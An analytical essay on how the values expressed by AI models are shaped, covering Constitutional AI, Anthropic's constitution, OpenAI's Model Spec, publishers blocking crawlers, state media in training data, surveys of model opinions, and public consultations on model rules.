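In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used written principles to train a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrite it. The new version advised against hacking. After repeating this several times for each prompt, they trained the model on the final answers.

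In the next stage, the retrained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed this AI feedback with human choices about helpfulness to form the preference data. Training then worked as it does with human ratings.

People still made most of the important decisions, although nobody labelled any answer as harmful. The researchers chose the ten or so principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and wrote the sample critiques that the model imitated. Crowdworkers' ratings had shaped the starting model. Other crowdworkers judged the finished one, with instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

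A shorter list of principles leaves more decisions to the model that applies them. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single instruction to do what is best for humanity could replace many specific ones. It partly could, for example by discouraging a model from saying it wanted power. But two people who both want the best for humanity can disagree about assisted dying, and a judging model has to settle such cases using what it learned from earlier text and ratings. This gives influence to whoever trained the judging model, usually the developer of the model being judged.

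### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document explaining how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations, write answers that fit the document and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can use all of this material to train later models. Anthropic also wants any other training of Claude to be consistent with the document, presumably including the instructions it gives human raters.

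In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgment to rules. They worry that if they taught Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. They accept that judgment is harder to predict and check. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but decided what went into the text.

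OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is written mainly for people to read. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it combines hard rules that users can't override with defaults that they can. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while one that opens with ethical questions is a violation. A rater whose mother died of lung cancer might well prefer the second answer, but would have to mark it as wrong when applying the Spec.

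Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company revises it often, and an update on 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how a model should respond to a question with a false premise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI doesn't explain in the Spec how it turns each rule into training data.

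One clear advantage of written rules over ratings is that outsiders can read them. Bai and colleagues point out that even if a developer published tens of thousands of preference labels, nobody could work out their combined effect. A critic of a written rule, such as the tobacco example, can quote it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) also stresses that a written constitution makes a model's intended values explicit, but it classifies Anthropic's as private. People outside the company can read it and object to it, but they have no vote on it.

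A developer doesn't need buyer power to do any of this. A start-up with three employees could write its own principles or copy Anthropic's, which are free for anyone to use. But AI feedback does make the developer less dependent on raters, so fewer people could affect the model by refusing or disagreeing.

### Which websites withdraw

A model also picks up opinions from its training text before anyone rates its answers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that in less than a year, websites had used crawler instructions to restrict about 5 percent of the text in C4 and other major training collections. Terms of service restricted nearly 45 percent. The study predicted that the remaining text would be older, with less news and fewer forum discussions.

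Reliable news sites have moved to block AI crawlers much faster than unreliable ones. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,179 reputable news sites with 493 that an independent ratings organisation considers sources of misinformation. The share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to about 60 percent in May 2025. The share among misinformation sites was 9.1 percent.

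Suppose a collection has 80 pages from reputable sites and 20 from misinformation sites. Just over half of the reputable sites bar OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and fewer than 5 percent of the misinformation sites do. If half of the reputable pages and 5 percent of the misinformation pages disappear, 40 reputable pages and 19 misinformation pages remain, and misinformation's share rises from 20 to 32 percent. A real collection would probably change less, because developers filter out poor sources, buy some licences and find copies of articles on other sites.

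The company that builds or hosts a website, rather than its owner, often decides to opt it out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Only 0.7 percent of the German sites opted out, compared with 3.8 percent of the Czech ones. Most of the difference came from these companies, whose default settings produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones, mainly through Shoptet, a platform for online shops.

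Defaults matter because few people change them. When a company turned the opt-out on for its customers, 60 to 95 percent of their sites had it, but at most 2.1 percent of customers turned it on when they had to do so themselves. One firm's decision can therefore remove a noticeable part of a small language's web from training. The missing Czech pages probably include many product descriptions and little political argument.

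Withdrawal also affects new text more than old text. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a collection of images and captions taken from Common Crawl, the public web archive, and found 353,000 sets of crawler instructions that named the archive's crawler. It suggests this is because owners withdrew permission after the archive had copied their pages. If a newspaper withdrew permission in 2024, its editorials from 2019 could still be in a training set, and a model would learn positions that the newspaper has since changed.

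Showing that withdrawal changes the views a model expresses is harder. Fan and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge when developers respected opt-outs, but their experiment measured test scores. A model trained without any Kenyan newspapers could do just as well on a biology exam. To measure the effect on viewpoints, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the withdrawn sites and compare what the two versions wrote about contested subjects.

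### Text that governments supply

Experiments that add text instead of removing it show that the mix of training text matters. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

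They then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. Documents added at the end of training may have more influence than the same documents scattered through trillions of words, so this result doesn't measure how much state media has shifted commercial models. But those models show a similar pattern. Nine human annotators, who didn't know which answer was which, rated a commercial model's Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one in 75.3 percent of comparisons.

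Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues say this result is a correlation, and they rely on the Llama experiment to show a cause. State media's influence could be greatest in languages with few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data.

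Low prices for training text could affect a model's views. A newspaper that lives on subscriptions has good reason to block a developer that offers it nothing, while a government that wants its version of events repeated will happily supply its articles for free. If developers pay very little, sources that need income leave, and a larger share of the remaining text comes from sources that want influence. Buyer power could produce such a low price, but so could a court ruling that training is fair use.

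Licences restore some of the missing text, but unevenly. If six of a country's ten newspapers block crawlers and a developer signs only the largest of them, it recovers that paper's reporting but not the other five's. OpenAI reportedly tends to sign one large publisher per country. It is unlikely to choose a small paper in a minority language, so the concerns of that paper's readers may be missing even from a model trained entirely on legal copies.

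A developer with its own platform has text that its rivals lack, but the people who post there aren't a cross-section of the public. A model trained heavily on posts from X would learn from people who like arguing about politics in short messages. It is difficult to tell how much the choice of text affects a model, because the platform's owner can also set the model's rules. The views in answers from Grok, the model made by X's sister company xAI, differ from those of its competitors, but Elon Musk has also said that he wants Grok's views to be closer to his own.

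### Whose opinions models express

Researchers usually measure a model's opinions by giving it a survey designed for people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave models questions from American opinion polls and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and not religious.

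Later studies have included more countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared eight models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. The models' answers were relatively close to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile, and further from opinion in Myanmar and Egypt. Asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to those of its speakers in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons.

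The Economist gave the same survey to 25 leading models in 2026, and Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the results at length. Most models' answers were more secular and valued personal freedom more than those of people in nearly every country. On questions from a survey of American voters, their answers were much closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', and only DeepSeek V3.2's were socially conservative. Training text alone can evidently produce values like these. Talkie, a model trained only on writing from before 1931, answered that God was extremely important and that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain".

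Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive, and compared their answers with those of 5,171 adults. On average, the models scored lower than the adults on all four, and their answers varied less. On a second questionnaire, with 119 possible positions, all eight models agreed on roughly half. Nobody has given the second questionnaire to a large human sample, so it isn't clear whether eight people would have agreed less.

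The study also suggests that the gloom may arise after pretraining. A version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained gave answers within or close to the human range. The finished version had also been trained on human preferences, and its answers described the world as significantly less good, less safe and less alive. This is only one pair of models, and Meta used several kinds of training between the two versions, so the raters may not be responsible.

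Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, rather than fill in questionnaires, which most people don't ask chatbots to do. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no party and usually came out near the centre. Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender.

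The Swedish result doesn't necessarily contradict The Economist's, because the centre of Swedish politics is to the left of the American one. A model that supports public health care looks left-wing by American standards but not by Swedish ones. The tasks also differ, since a survey makes a model choose an answer, while an essay can present both sides.

Models' survey answers also change easily with the prompt. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that telling models they were tax accountants changed some of their positions, and telling them they helped clients evade taxes changed more of them. A one-paragraph prompt about mindfulness and compassion changed over half. Companies that build products on a model usually add their own instructions, so their customers may see different opinions from those reported in a study.

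A model could match majority opinion perfectly and still be narrow, since the minority's view might never appear in its answers. A developer may also have good reasons not to copy public opinion. If most people in a country held a false belief about vaccines, a model that repeated it would score well on this kind of measure and give dangerous advice.

### Asking the public

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more emphasis on impartiality. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. The researchers decided which proposals to remove and how to turn the rest into principles. Anthropic later added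 one rule based on the project, about treating disabled people with understanding, to the principles for Claude 3.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader consultation that OpenAI ran that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

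Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers had a reasonable case for keeping the final say, because participants saw one conversation at a time and might approve a persuasive political message without considering the effect of sending a million of them. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood them.

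The consultation could change OpenAI's rules only where people disagreed with the company. OpenAI would have kept the other rules anyway, so the 80 percent figure isn't evidence that the public had influence. OpenAI could show how much influence participants had by promising in advance either to adopt any change that, say, two thirds of them supported or to publish its reasons for refusing.

Independent consultations can include more people but have no power over developers, who can ignore the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and can show a company what people in Nairobi or Jakarta want from a chatbot.

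### Testing whether concentration narrows values

When only a few companies make the leading models, fewer people decide how those models behave, but the models don't necessarily express a narrower range of values. Five competing developers could each survey the public, adopt the majority view on every question and end up with models that agree. A single developer could offer one model with ten settings, each reflecting a different outlook.

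Models from very different companies sometimes end up close together. The investor Tunguz points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were neighbours in The Economist's results. Google and Alibaba work under different governments and are unlikely to have hired many of the same raters. In Grok's case, by contrast, one powerful owner has widened the range of available models.

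Similar training text could explain convergence without buyer power. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models chosen because their training collections don't overlap. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and positions on eight policy issues were similar across the collections. The positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those in the models' output.

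None of the three organisations that made these models dominates the market for human data, so buyer power can't easily explain the resemblance, though the study doesn't rule out its effect elsewhere. All three collections draw on the public web, so they are less independent than they look. A correlation across eight issues also can't show how much of a model's opinion comes from its text. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in its pretraining data, so decisions made after pretraining could matter too.

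An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would start with one base model and a large pool of raters, and ask the raters in private what they thought about a set of contested questions. They would then assign the raters at random to five arrangements and use each group's labels to train five copies of the model:

| Arrangement | Who buys the ratings | Who writes the guidelines | Can raters lose work for disagreeing? |
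|---|---|---|---|
| A | One buyer | The buyer | Yes |
| B | One buyer | The buyer | No |
| C | Five competing buyers | The same guidelines as in A | Yes, but they can switch buyers |
| D | Five competing buyers | Each buyer separately | Yes, but they can switch buyers |
| E | One buyer | A representative public panel | No |

The experiment would measure how much of the raters' private range of opinion survives in each of the five models. If B preserves more than A, fear of losing work was suppressing opinions. If C preserves more than A, competition for raters helps even when the rules are identical. If D preserves more than C, the gain comes from having several sets of rules. If E preserves as much as D, one developer that consults widely can replace several competitors.

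If all five arrangements give similar results, the base model's text or the training method probably matters more than the market for ratings. Repeating the experiment with base models trained on different text would help show which of the two is responsible. It would also show whether a developer could widen the range of views in its models' output more cheaply by licensing neglected newspapers than by changing how it treats raters.

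Researchers could also look for a similar test in the real market. Suppose a second data vendor starts hiring in Ethiopia, giving people who rate answers in Amharic another possible employer, while nothing changes for raters in Thailand. If the next version of a chatbot expressed a wider range of views in Amharic but not in Thai, competition for raters would be a plausible cause. The two languages would have to be very different, because Waight and colleagues found that training in Chinese also changed a model's answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.
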